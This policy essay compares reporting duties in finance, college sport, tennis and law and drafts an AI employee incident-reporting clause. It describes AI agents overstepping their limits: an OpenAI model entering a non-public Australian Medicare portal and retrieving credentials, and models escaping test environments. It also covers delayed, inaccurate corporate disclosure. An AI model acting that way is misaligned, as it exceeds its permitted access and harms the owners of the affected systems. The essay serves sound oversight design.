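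Failure to cooperate is a separate offence and, under the guidelines, presumptively a Level I offence, the most serious class. Investigators will normally charge someone who refuses an interview or withholds records relevant to the suspected violation. They will also charge someone who tries to persuade others to keep quiet or lie, particularly if that person has authority over them, as a coach does over a player. A ban on pressuring others is especially important in an AI company's rule, because a manager may ask a junior engineer to say nothing without lying himself.

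The NCAA treats false answers slightly more leniently. It considers how long the false statement stood and whether the person corrected it voluntarily or only after investigators pressed them. Someone who panics and lies in a first interview, then calls back the next morning to correct it, has a fair chance of avoiding a charge.

A March 2026 decision shows the limits of these requirements. In early 2025 the NCAA learnt of suspicious betting on four basketball games played by North Carolina A&T State University. Its investigators interviewed five players and copied the contents of their phones. Ryan Forrest's phone held photographs of him with large amounts of cash, taken around the time of the games. The investigators then asked Forrest and a teammate, Landon Glasper, for financial records and second interviews.

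According to the NCAA's *Negotiated Resolution* (2026), the investigators sent their requests through the university in April and May 2025, and both players ignored them. In July the investigators emailed the players directly to ask for bank, Cash App and Apple Pay records, and neither replied. In September Forrest said he would not take part. Glasper supplied some records in October but then stopped responding, even after a final warning with a deadline. A panel found that both players had committed Level I violations by failing to cooperate. The panel treated their silence in the proceedings as acceptance of the terms, and found no violation by the university.

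Both players are now ineligible for NCAA sport, and only a member university can help them regain eligibility. The penalty probably matters little to them, since Forrest has not enrolled at another NCAA university and Glasper is playing professionally in Serbia. Penalties for silence are meant to make people talk, but they work only on those who still want something from the body imposing them. According to the NCAA's *2 former North Carolina A&T student-athletes failed to cooperate with sports betting* (2026), the players' conduct prevented investigators from determining whether any betting violation had occurred.

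A criminal case also changes a member's incentive to cooperate. Another of the NCAA's *Negotiated Resolution* (2026) documents describes a Kennesaw State University player whom federal prosecutors indicted for wire fraud and bribery in January 2026. In March his lawyer told the NCAA that he would not take part in its case, and the NCAA treated that as a Level I violation too. Almost any defence lawyer would have advised him to stay silent. Losing eligibility matters far less than a federal conviction, so a private body has the least leverage in the most serious cases.

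### Tennis makes silence about an offer an offence

The Tennis Anti-Corruption Program, which the International Tennis Integrity Agency enforces, requires each professional player to tell the agency as soon as possible about any offer of money or other benefit to influence a match or supply inside information. A player must also report any corruption offence they know or suspect somebody else has committed.

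A player who turns down a bribe and plays to win still commits an offence by telling nobody about the offer. The reasoning is that a fixer who is refused will approach another player, and the agency can warn others only if it hears of the first attempt.

In 2018 the sport's integrity body banned the Argentine player Federico Coria for eight months and fined him $10,000 solely for failing to report corrupt approaches he received in 2015. It suspended six months of the ban on condition that he commit no further breach, so he missed about two months of tennis. One case is weak evidence of whether such penalties deter anyone, but it shows that a body can punish a failure to report without proving that anybody fixed a match.

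The tennis duty covers near misses, which the frontier AI laws leave out. Its closest counterpart in an AI company would be a rule that engineers must report any instruction to delete logs or keep an incident quiet, even if they refuse to follow it. The knowledge test is harder to apply in an AI company. A player knows when a stranger has offered him cash to lose a set, but a suspicion about somebody else is much vaguer. If an AI company punished engineers for every unreported suspicion about a model's behaviour, they would report everything.

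### Lawyers must report other lawyers, and mostly don't

The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, publishes model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state adopts them. Model Rule 8.3 requires a lawyer to inform the disciplinary authority when she "knows" that another lawyer has broken the rules in a way that raises a substantial question about the other lawyer's honesty or fitness to practise. The rule doesn't require lawyers to report themselves.

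"Knows" means actual knowledge, though a disciplinary body may infer it from the circumstances. A lawyer who strongly suspects misconduct but decides not to investigate is therefore fairly safe, while a brokerage firm would not be under FINRA's test. The rule covers only serious misconduct because, according to the Association's official commentary, many states once required lawyers to report every violation, and that duty proved unenforceable.

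The confidentiality exception removes much of the remaining duty to report. Rule 8.3 does not require a lawyer to reveal information protected by client confidentiality, which covers almost everything a lawyer learns while acting for a client. Lawyers usually discover each other's misconduct through that work. The commentary suggests that a lawyer encourage the client to consent to a report, but the client may refuse.

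In 1988 the Illinois Supreme Court suspended a lawyer, James Himmel, for a year for not reporting another lawyer's theft. His client's previous lawyer had kept about $23,000 of her share of an accident settlement. Himmel negotiated an agreement under which that lawyer would pay her $75,000 and she would not pursue criminal, civil or disciplinary action against him. She did not want Himmel to report the theft, but the court refused to treat her wishes as an excuse. The state's reporting rule then excused only privileged information, and the privilege did not apply because the client had discussed the theft with other people present. Under the Model Rule's broader exception, Himmel could probably have stayed silent.

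Losing a year of practice seems a somewhat harsh penalty for Himmel, who served his client well and took no fee. But the settlement he negotiated required the client to stay silent in exchange for the return of the money, and the lawyer who stole it could have gone on to steal from other clients. AI companies use similar terms when they settle with a departing employee or an injured customer on condition that nobody talks.

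It is hard to establish how often lawyers comply, because an unreported breach leaves no record. Writers on legal ethics generally regard the rule as widely ignored, and discipline for silence alone is rare. Illinois is the exception. After the *Himmel* decision, which suspended a well-meaning lawyer for failing to report, lawyers' reports to the state's disciplinary commission rose sharply, and they have since run to hundreds a year. Some of those reports are surely tactical complaints about opponents, but the suspension still seems to have changed behaviour in Illinois more than the text of the rule has elsewhere.

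California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, did not require lawyers to report other lawyers' misconduct until August 2023, after Tom Girardi, a prominent lawyer, was found to have stolen from his clients. Lawyers there must report when they know of "credible evidence" of certain kinds of misconduct, a standard that requires more than suspicion but less than knowledge that the misconduct happened. This standard would suit an engineer on the first day of an incident better than the one in the Model Rule or the tennis rule.

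### The four rulebooks compared

| Rulebook | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers the duty | If someone refuses to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, firms | The firm, to FINRA, within 30 days | It knew or should have known of a listed event, or reasonably should have concluded that a serious breach occurred | Fine, suspension or expulsion |
| FINRA, staff | The employee, to the firm, promptly | A listed event exists | Fine, suspension or bar |
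| NCAA | Staff and athletes, usually to the university; the university, to the NCAA | A perceived or potential violation | A charge presumed to be Level I; athletes become ineligible |
| Tennis | The player, to the integrity agency, as soon as possible | A corrupt offer, or knowledge or suspicion of another person's offence | Exclusion from competition until the player complies |
| Lawyers | The lawyer, to the state disciplinary authority | Actual knowledge of serious misconduct | Discipline, unless the lawyer claims a valid privilege |

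FINRA and the NCAA make the organisation responsible for the external report, and employees normally report internally. Tennis players are self-employed, and lawyers owe duties that override their firm's wishes, so both report directly to the authority. An AI engineer is in the same position as a broker under FINRA because she has an employer. Her employer also holds the logs, so internal reporting makes sense as the normal route, but it fails when the person she would report to is hiding the incident.

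### Why a private body can demand answers

The privilege against self-incrimination in the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from forcing people to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. It restrains only the government, so a private body can make answering questions a condition of membership. The body can expel a member who refuses, but it cannot imprison them.

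FINRA warns witnesses about this. In a 2014 case, it told a witness named Lubetsky that it was not a governmental agency and therefore did not recognise the privilege in any of its proceedings. It added that refusing to answer could lead to a bar from the industry, and that it routinely gives the SEC access to its files. Tennis players give up the privilege by contract. By entering a tournament, a player agrees to waive any legal right or privilege to withhold what the agency demands.

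For decades, brokers have challenged FINRA's position that it is a private body, and they have almost always lost. In 2026 a broker charged with poor supervision asked FINRA to dismiss his case on constitutional grounds and to give him a jury. The hearing officer refused both requests in *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026), which collects the precedents. The hearing officer works for FINRA and so is not neutral on whether it is private, but the order relies on court decisions, including one from April 2026 in which a federal judge in Washington wrote that "the question is not close". The order also cites *NCAA v. Tarkanian* (1988), in which the US Supreme Court held that the NCAA was a private actor even when it pressed a state university to discipline its basketball coach.

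Courts set limits by treating a private body's demand as government action if the government coerced the body or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. Jacobs (2002), in *D.L. Cromwell Investments, Inc. v. NASD Regulation, Inc.*, applied that test for a federal appeals court in New York. FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had demanded interviews with employees of a brokerage while the FBI and federal prosecutors were investigating the same share trades. The NASD and the investigators had exchanged documents and progress updates. A small NASD unit that helped prosecutors shared a secretary with one of the NASD's own enforcement lawyers.

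The court still found no government action, because the NASD had made the demands in its own investigation, without prompting from the government. Jacobs accepted that the unit helping prosecutors might well be a government actor while it did that work, but held that this did not make the rest of the organisation one. Cooperation on this scale is evidently allowed if the private investigators can show that the questions were their own.

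Frank Quattrone, a well-known technology banker, came closer to winning. In February 2003 two prosecutors' offices opened criminal investigations into possible document destruction at his bank, and on the same day the NASD demanded his testimony. The NASD was running its inquiry jointly with the SEC and the New York Stock Exchange, as the SEC's staff had emphasised in a letter to Quattrone's lawyer. He declined to testify until the criminal cases were over. The NASD barred him, although he had by then testified in full.

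The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Frank P. Quattrone* (2006) set aside the NASD's bar on Quattrone because the NASD had decided his liability without a hearing on the facts. The SEC did not decide whether he had a right to stay silent. A private body that runs a joint investigation with the government therefore risks losing its cases, even where no court has ruled that the privilege against self-incrimination applies.

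The question is still not fully settled. In April 2025 a federal judge refused to stop FINRA from compelling a New York financial adviser to testify, according to Law360's *Smith v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2025). She found no likelihood of irreparable harm, which is a narrower ground than rejecting his constitutional claim. The adviser dropped the challenge in July (Jarvis, 2025, *Adviser Drops FINRA 5th Amendment Challenge*). A separate decision, *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), restricts FINRA's power to penalize firms, not its power to question them. The federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm with immediate effect before the SEC has had a chance to review the expulsion.

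FINRA can bar a broker from the industry for refusing to answer its questions, even if he invokes the privilege against self-incrimination. Lawyers are treated differently because the state licenses them. In *Spevack v. Klein* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not disbar a lawyer for invoking the privilege.

### What an AI company could copy

An AI company already has some of the power over its staff that FINRA has over its members. It is a private employer, so the Fifth Amendment does not stop it from dismissing an engineer who refuses to explain what happened to incident logs. It could write a duty to answer such questions into its employment contracts now.

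Whoever questions employees would have to act independently of the government. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge in New York found that prosecutors had in effect outsourced their investigation of Deutsche Bank to the bank's own lawyers. The bank had told an employee to answer questions or be fired, and the judge treated his answers as compelled by the government. If California's attorney general told Halden AI whom to interview and what to ask, Halden's engineer could later argue that prosecutors must not use her answers.

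The state can compel a company more easily than an individual, because a corporation cannot claim the privilege against self-incrimination. A legislature can therefore let a regulator demand a developer's logs, messages and test records without adopting any part of FINRA's model. Compulsion by a private body helps only when the regulator needs an individual to explain the records or describe something nobody wrote down.

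A statute or an industry agreement could adopt many of these rules without requiring membership or a licence. They include the "should have known" test, the list of datable events, the duty to report staff discipline, and the rule that an employee must personally answer a request addressed to her. The statute or agreement could also adopt the NCAA's separate offence of pressuring a witness and its leniency toward prompt corrections. Given lawyers' experience with confidentiality, it should expressly state that no non-disclosure agreement excuses silence. Otherwise engineers will assume that theirs does, since nearly everything they know about a model is confidential.

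The penalties are harder to apply to AI companies' staff, since an engineer who refuses to answer can resign and join another laboratory. Her old employer could require former staff to cooperate, but it would have to sue her to enforce the promise, whereas FINRA can bar a broker who has left his firm. An industry body could have a similar power if every major developer agreed not to hire people it had barred. A barred researcher could still accept an offer from a company outside the agreement, much as the NCAA's penalties do not restrict Glasper in Serbia.

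A government licence for senior AI staff would make a bar from the industry easier to enforce, but *Spevack* would probably then apply, and a licensed engineer could refuse to incriminate herself without losing her licence. A body that Congress created, with a board mostly appointed by the government, would have the same problem, because the Supreme Court's test treats such a corporation as part of the government. A drafter who wants to compel individuals to testify needs a body that is private in fact and that people can't leave without serious harm to their careers in the industry.

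## Writing the employee's duty to report

An AI company can write a duty to report into its employment contracts without waiting for legislation, but if the wording is vague, employees will be able to argue that the duty doesn't apply. The breach of an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent is a good case for testing the wording. The Australian government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, so outsiders can date most of the steps.

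### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model should have used published statistics, but had trouble finding them and discovered a way into the non-public part of a statistics service belonging to the agency Services Australia. There it ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that it accessed anyone's medical records.

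Information Age reconstructed the later steps from the released documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily sweep | 85 |
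| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 89 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials have all heard | 93 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |

The breach seems to have gone undetected for the first 55 days. The review that found it in August covered billions of training and evaluation runs. Nothing public suggests that an employee noticed the breach in June and kept quiet, so requiring employees to report might have achieved nothing in that period.

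OpenAI knew for the next 29 days and did not tell Australia. Jason Kwon told the hearing that "we wanted to understand more of the facts" first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It remains unclear who decided to wait and when the security team told senior managers. If the team told them on the first day, the employees did what they should have and the company failed to report.

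Even with the extra month, OpenAI's notice to Services Australia was inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among what the model retrieved, according to the text Gibson reproduces. OpenAI was also slow to disclose the German wiki incident. Its officials knew for weeks and said nothing while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, according to the Reuters report in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

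Australia plans to require companies to report AI safety incidents. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* describes a government review whose 18 recommendations include mandatory reporting within set deadlines. The government has accepted all 18 and expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Neither account mentions a duty on individual employees.

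### Whom the duty binds

The broadest option is to give the duty to everyone who works for the company, including an accountant who overhears something at lunch. This avoids disputes about whether someone was on a team the duty covers. The weakness is that if forty people see the same alert in a shared channel, each can assume that someone else has reported it, and the company would look absurd if it punished all forty.

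A duty that applies only to safety and security staff is easier to teach and enforce. It would have covered the Medicare breach from 12 August, since the security team wrote the incident up. But the people running a test often see trouble first. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its own report on the attack, acknowledged that it had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation run. A duty that left out the researchers running such an evaluation would not cover the earliest warning.

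Binding only supervisors puts the duty on people with the power to act, but it also makes them safer from liability if they never hear about an incident. This choice has failed if an inquiry finds that several junior staff knew about an incident and nobody told a manager.

It is probably best to put a light duty on everyone and a heavier one on supervisors and on safety and security staff. Ordinary employees would report what they have seen. Supervisors would have to forward every report they receive, even if they think it isn't worth forwarding. Once an event is in a shared incident log, colleagues who know only what the log already shows wouldn't need to report it again, so forty people in the same channel wouldn't all have to file the same report.

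Contractors need the same clause in their own contracts. This matters most for outside testing companies such as Irregular, whose staff may see a breakout before the developer does.

### What employees must report

A list of events that someone can observe in a log or a conversation suits the employee's duty to report for the same reasons that it suits the company's duty to the government. It avoids the problems with two alternatives. A duty to report "illegal acts" or "serious harm" forces an engineer to form a legal opinion before reporting. A duty to report every safety concern would cover a chatbot's rude answer as well as a break-in, and the people reading the reports would soon stop reading carefully.

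The list needs to treat borderline cases carefully, as the Australian incidents show. OpenAI's models interacted with the systems of four agencies in June, and Gibson gives the company's account of each. The Medicare portal incident is easy to classify. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI considers it unclear how much of this the department meant to leave open. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model used a public mapping tool and got back configuration details and operational logs. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and what they did download seems to have been public.

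An employee required to report only the exposure of personal records could have stayed silent about all four incidents. A rule limited to successful break-ins would cover the Medicare incident but not the failed attempt at the Institute, and people could dispute whether it covered those in Victoria and New South Wales. The clause should therefore include attempts, and an employee who can't tell whether access was allowed should report it and let someone else find out.

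The list should also include requests to delete records or keep quiet, because an employee knows at once when she has received one. This would be the counterpart of the tennis rule on corrupt offers.

### How much an employee must know

An *actual knowledge* test is the fairest to the employee and the easiest to evade. Halden's engineer sees that the agent used a password to log in to a haulage firm's server, but she doesn't know that the password was stolen or that the firm hadn't agreed to take part in the test. Under an actual knowledge rule, she can wait until she is sure, and by then Halden may have deleted the logs. A company that chooses this rule by mistake will receive few reports, and after each incident employees will say they were waiting for confirmation.

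FINRA's "should have known" test for firms suits a company better than a person, because a company can hire more people to read alerts. An engineer who may lose her job over an alert she didn't open will forward every alert she gets.

*Reasonable suspicion* falls between the two. It depends on what she saw and what a sensible person in her job would have made of it. Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 applies a test of this kind to staff at banks and other regulated businesses. An employee who knows or suspects that someone is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to suspect it, must report it, and faces up to five years in prison if she does not. She complies by telling the firm's nominated officer, who then has a separate duty to tell the authorities. She has a defence if she suspected nothing and her employer never trained her.

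Prison seems far too harsh for an engineer who misread a log, but the rest of the British scheme would transfer well. The training defence is particularly sensible because it gives the employer a reason to explain the duty to its staff.

### To whom, and how fast

Most employees would tell their manager about an incident. The manager understands the work and can stop a test, but may also have a launch date to meet, and a report can become vaguer each time it passes to another manager. Reporting straight to a regulator avoids these problems, but the regulator would receive fragments from people who have each seen only part of the incident. A better default is a small incident desk outside the product teams, which should be open at weekends and send a time-stamped receipt for every report.

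The clause must give the employee another route when the incident desk is part of the problem. "If the recipient is implicated" is poor wording for this, because she would have to accuse somebody before she could use the other route. Three observable conditions work better: the recipient took part in the event, told her not to report it, or hasn't acknowledged her report within a day. In any of these cases, she reports to a named member of the board.

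A right to report externally is enough for ordinary staff. A duty to go to a regulator if the board member does nothing either would catch a company whose leaders are all hiding an incident, but it would also punish an employee for failing to take the step most likely to end her career, at a time when her legal protection may be incomplete. The head of the incident desk could owe a stronger duty, as the British nominated officer does, since the company can choose, pay and protect that person with the risk in mind.

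A duty to report "promptly" is too vague. An engineer, her manager and the manager's director could each take a week and consider that prompt, but the company's own deadline will be as short as 72 hours in New York from 2027. If the limit is too long, logs may also disappear before anyone asks for them. A limit of 24 hours is workable if the first report can be short and the employee can correct it later. If the model is still running, she should report at once.

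If OpenAI had had a 24-hour reporting limit, the incident desk would have heard of the Medicare breach by 13 August. The company would clearly have been responsible for any delay after that.

### A model clause

> 1. If you learn facts that would make a reasonable person in your job suspect a reportable event, tell the incident desk within 24 hours, or at once if the model is still running. Do not wait until you are sure or know the cause.
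> 2. These are reportable events: (a) one of our models enters, or tries to enter, a system, account or dataset without permission, or you cannot tell whether it had permission; (b) one of our models hides its actions from us or interferes with a monitor; (c) someone outside the company complains of (a) or (b); (d) anyone asks you to delete, alter or withhold records of such an event, or to keep quiet about it.
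> 3. You do not have to repeat what the incident log already shows.
> 4. If you supervise others, forward every report you receive, unedited, within the same time limits. You may add your opinion, but you may not decide that the event needs no report.
> 5. If the incident desk took part in the event, told you not to report it, or has not acknowledged your report within 24 hours, report to the director named on the incident page.
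> 6. Keep every record you have of the event. No confidentiality agreement limits this duty, and you may go to a public authority at any time.
> 7. We will not discipline you for an honest mistake that you report on time. We may discipline you if you knowingly fail to report, or if you avoid learning something so that you do not have to report it.

Halden's engineer opens the alert on Monday morning, so under this clause she must report it by Tuesday morning, even if she has already found and fixed the faulty configuration. Her manager can add that he thinks the event was trivial, but he cannot hold the report until after the launch.

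Paragraph 7 covers only honest mistakes. An engineer who deliberately released an agent onto a rival's servers can't escape discipline by reporting herself the next morning.

### When the company knows

SB 53 does not define the "discovery" that starts its reporting period. A company can discover an incident only through people and machines, so a court or a better statute has to establish whose knowledge counts.

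A company can legally know something its board doesn't. The Privy Council in London ruled on this in 1995, in *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission*. Two of Meridian's investment managers had secretly used its funds to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. The law required anyone with such a stake to disclose it as soon as they knew they had it. Meridian argued that its board hadn't known. Lord Hoffmann held that the company knew what the managers with authority to buy the shares knew, partly because counting only the board's knowledge would reward companies for monitoring their managers as little as possible. By the same reasoning, an AI developer knows what the person in charge of a test knows.

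US courts have sometimes gone further and added together what different employees know. A customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports that the law required. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge, and in 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction. Other courts have been reluctant to follow. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury find that a contractor knew of fraud by combining innocent facts known to different people. That caution makes sense for fraud, which requires a guilty mind, but combining employees' knowledge is less troubling for a reporting deadline because the company can design its systems to bring the information together.

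US health privacy rules offer wording that an AI law could copy almost unchanged. They treat a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the first day that any member of its workforce or any agent, other than the person who committed the breach, knew of it or would have known of it through reasonable diligence. Under the same wording, an AI company would be treated as having discovered an incident on the day an engineer first saw it, even if she told nobody. The case for holding the company to this strict standard is that it hired her, trained her and wrote the reporting clause she ignored.

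Contractors are harder to cover. The hospital rule applies to agents, meaning people who act on the hospital's behalf and under its control, and an independent testing company may not be one. European data protection law requires a company that processes data for a client to tell the client of a breach without undue delay, and regulators generally treat the client as aware once it has been told. An AI rule could go a little further and treat the developer as knowing anything its tester has known for 24 hours, even if the tester hasn't reported it. Developers would then write strict notice terms into their testing contracts.

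An automated monitor's alert is evidence of what the company could have found out, but it doesn't mean anyone there knew. If the reporting period starts with every alert, it will start hundreds of times a day, usually when there is nothing to report, and Sidhu and colleagues already describe checking large numbers of alerts as a significant burden on staff. If it starts only when a person opens the alert, the company's best legal strategy is to leave alerts unopened. A workable compromise would be to treat a high-severity alert as discovered 48 hours after the monitor raises it, whether or not anyone has opened it. Companies would be tempted to relabel alerts as low severity, so an auditor would have to check a sample of the low-severity ones.

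On any of these tests, OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach by 12 August, because its security team had documented it. The "reasonable diligence" wording might move the discovery date back to June, since a careful company that had seen models escape in late May might have started looking for other escapes then. OpenAI could reply that finding this one took a special search through billions of runs. Both arguments are plausible, and a regulator would need the company's records to choose between them.

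### Deterring deliberate ignorance

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court said that wilful blindness requires someone to believe that a fact very probably exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who tells an engineer "don't write that down, and don't tell me" may well meet this test, but a company that never bought a decent monitoring system probably doesn't, since it can deny having believed any particular fact.

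For this reason, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and its companion recommendations for California address more than how to define an incident. LawAI wants California to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to preserve the evidence for five years. Failing to maintain those procedures would then be a breach in itself, and a regulator could prove it without finding an incident that the company missed.

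OpenAI's recent search shows why searching for incidents is worth requiring. Information Age reports that the company is searching about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at more than $500,000 a day, and has notified over 100 organisations of incidents. The search now reaches back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A developer that didn't search would have had far less to report, and might look safer. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email.

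Much still depends on what counts as "reasonable." Few developers could afford to spend half a million dollars a day, and a rule that required it would mainly protect the largest. A modest minimum could require someone to compare where each agent went with where it was allowed to go, keep the logs, and read the serious alerts within a set time.

### What AI companies require of their staff now

The law mostly gives employees a way to report incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered staff report dangers anonymously and to update them monthly on the investigation, according to Kodama and Chen. Companies that signed the EU Code must maintain channels for raising concerns. Neither the act nor the Code requires employees to use these channels.

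OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) comes closer to imposing a duty to report. It covers employees, interns and contractors. For misconduct by people, the company writes "we expect you to tell us". For AI safety concerns, it asks staff to come forward if discussion hasn't resolved the matter, and calls doing so "appropriate and encouraged". The company expects managers to escalate issues promptly. The policy contains no penalty specifically for staying silent.

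If an agent breaks into a government portal on its own, the weaker wording applies, because OpenAI lists unsafe model behaviour under safety concerns rather than misconduct. It defines misconduct as conduct that violates law or policy or creates a health and safety risk in the workplace. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Safety concerns have no such timetable, and OpenAI does not treat their review as a formal investigation. That may be right for a disagreement over whether a model is ready to launch, where reasonable colleagues differ, but it is a poor fit for a break-in, which is a specific event with a victim.

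The policy has two further gaps in incident reporting. OpenAI asks contractors to go to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency, which adds a step before a report reaches OpenAI. Both of the extra channels for safety concerns lead to the compliance team, so an employee who distrusts that team has to find another manager or report outside the company. The policy is generous about outside reports, since staff may contact an authority at any time without telling the company, and it mentions the California attorney general's hotline.

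Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 promised a process through which staff "may anonymously notify" a senior official of possible breaches. Like the framework quoted earlier, under which any employee "can" raise concerns, this wording permits reporting but doesn't require it. Employee handbooks that outsiders can't read may impose stricter duties.

### Whether duties change behaviour

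The closest experiment is in *The Incentives Matrix*, a 2010 paper by the law professors Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel. They gave a representative panel of more than 2,000 US employees scenarios about illegal conduct at work. Depending on the version, the law offered a reward for reporting, protected people who reported from retaliation, imposed a duty to report, or fined those who stayed silent. Feldman and Lobel then asked the employees how likely they were to report.

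What made people willing to report depended on how wrong the conduct seemed to them. When they found it seriously offensive, duties and protection worked well and money added little. A small reward could make people less willing to report than no reward, perhaps because it made reporting seem like badly paid work rather than a moral act. Large rewards helped more when the conduct troubled people less. People also thought money would sway others more than it would sway them.

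These are survey answers, and it is easier to say you would report something than to do it. The scenarios also involved people breaking the law. An engineer may feel no moral outrage about an AI agent that wandered into a statistics portal and did no damage. If Feldman and Lobel are right about what makes a duty to report work, it may be weakest for near misses, where the company needs it most. Training would have to teach employees that near misses matter.

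Child protection provides evidence of how a duty to report affects real behaviour. In 2009 Western Australia began requiring doctors, nurses, teachers and police officers to report suspected sexual abuse of children. Ben Mathews and colleagues compared the three years before the law with the four years after it. Reports from these professions rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, and the cases that investigators substantiated rose from 160 a year to 327. The law seems to have greatly increased reporting and helped investigators identify twice as many abused children. But investigators substantiated a smaller share of reports, about one in four before the law and one in seven or eight afterwards. Publicity and training came with the law, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the legal duty alone.

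Requiring every employee to report is less promising. Some US states require all adults to report suspected child abuse, while others require it only of certain professions. Grace Ho and colleagues compared the two groups of states in 2017 and found no sign that the universal duty led to more confirmed cases of physical abuse. That is a reason to focus training on the staff who run and monitor the models and to give them the heavier duty, even if the clause formally covers the whole company.

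Banking shows how penalizing only the failure to report can lead to too many reports. US banks must report suspicious transactions and can face very large fines for missing one. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that at the median bank about 4% of these reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure may understate the reports' value, because the institute wants lighter rules and a report can be useful years later without anyone contacting the bank. Still, it fits a model that the economist Előd Takáts published in 2011, in which high fines for failing to report lead banks to report transactions they don't really suspect, until the authorities can no longer identify the serious ones.

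An AI company that dismissed engineers for every missed report would probably get the same result. It can check for this by tracking the share of internal reports that lead to any action. If that share falls to a few percent, the list of reportable events is too long or the penalty for missing one is too high.

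## Where liability should fall: the employee or the firm

Every AI reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions falls on a model's provider, a business that deploys the model, an online intermediary or a public body, rather than on an employee. Economists who study corporate wrongdoing have a strong argument for this arrangement, but it depends on conditions that a frontier developer may not meet.

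### The case for penalising only the firm

If a company must pay for all the harm its employees cause, it has a reason to make them careful. It can train them, check their work, withhold a bonus or dismiss them, and it usually knows better than a court who made the mistake. The state can therefore fine the company and leave its managers to supervise and discipline employees. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, add that the company will raise its prices to cover the harm, so customers will buy less of a dangerous product. Even a company that can't control how careful its staff are will do less of a risky activity if it has to pay for the accidents, according to FindLaw's entry on vicarious liability.

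It would hardly matter whether the law penalised the company or its employees if they could all afford the penalty and bargain easily, because an engineer who might face a fine would ask for higher pay, and a company that might face one would write a stricter contract. Making the firm liable becomes more useful as the gap between the harm employees can do and what they own grows. That gap is wide at an AI company, where one engineer's mistake in setting up a test could cost other businesses more than she will ever earn.

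In the US, however, an AI developer is normally liable only if it was careless, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Courts impose liability without fault for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but they hesitate to add to the list. If a model breaks into another company's servers even though everyone at the developer took reasonable care, the developer may owe the victim nothing. It then has less reason to supervise its staff than Polinsky and Shavell assume.

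### When the firm cannot punish hard enough

Polinsky and Shavell's main point is that a company can take only a limited amount of money from an employee. In their example, a worker has a 4% chance of causing an accident that does $500,000 of harm if he is careless, and a 1% chance if he is careful. Being careful costs him effort worth $2,000 but reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so he should be careful.

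The most an employer can do to punish the employee after an accident is withhold his pay, about $32,000. Carelessness raises his chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, an average loss of just under $1,000. Being careful would take effort he values at $2,000, so he is careless. A larger penalty on the company doesn't change this, because the company already threatens to withhold all the pay it can.

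Now suppose the state can fine him another $100,000. An accident would then cost him about $133,000, so reducing the risk by the same three percentage points is worth $4,000 to him, and he takes care. The company has to pay him slightly more for the risk of a fine, but it still gains. Its cost per worker falls from $50,000 to $37,000 if the law reduces the company's own liability by the amount of his fine.

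The state can collect more from an employee than an employer can, because it can jail people who don't pay, and people facing jail will borrow from relatives. An employer that sues has to find the employee's money first. Dismissal is also a weak threat when the employee can easily get another job, as many AI engineers can. If even a large fine is too small to deter the employee, Polinsky and Shavell consider prison. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) call prison a second-best alternative, since society pays for it and loses the prisoner's work.

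The firm and the employee should be liable on different terms. Polinsky and Shavell would make the firm pay whenever its employee causes harm, but would penalise the employee only if he fell below a set standard of care. This gives him a strong incentive to meet the standard, because doing so removes his penalty entirely. A duty to report fits this design well. An engineer could face the full penalty for saying nothing, but would face none if he reported within 24 hours, however bad the incident turned out to be.

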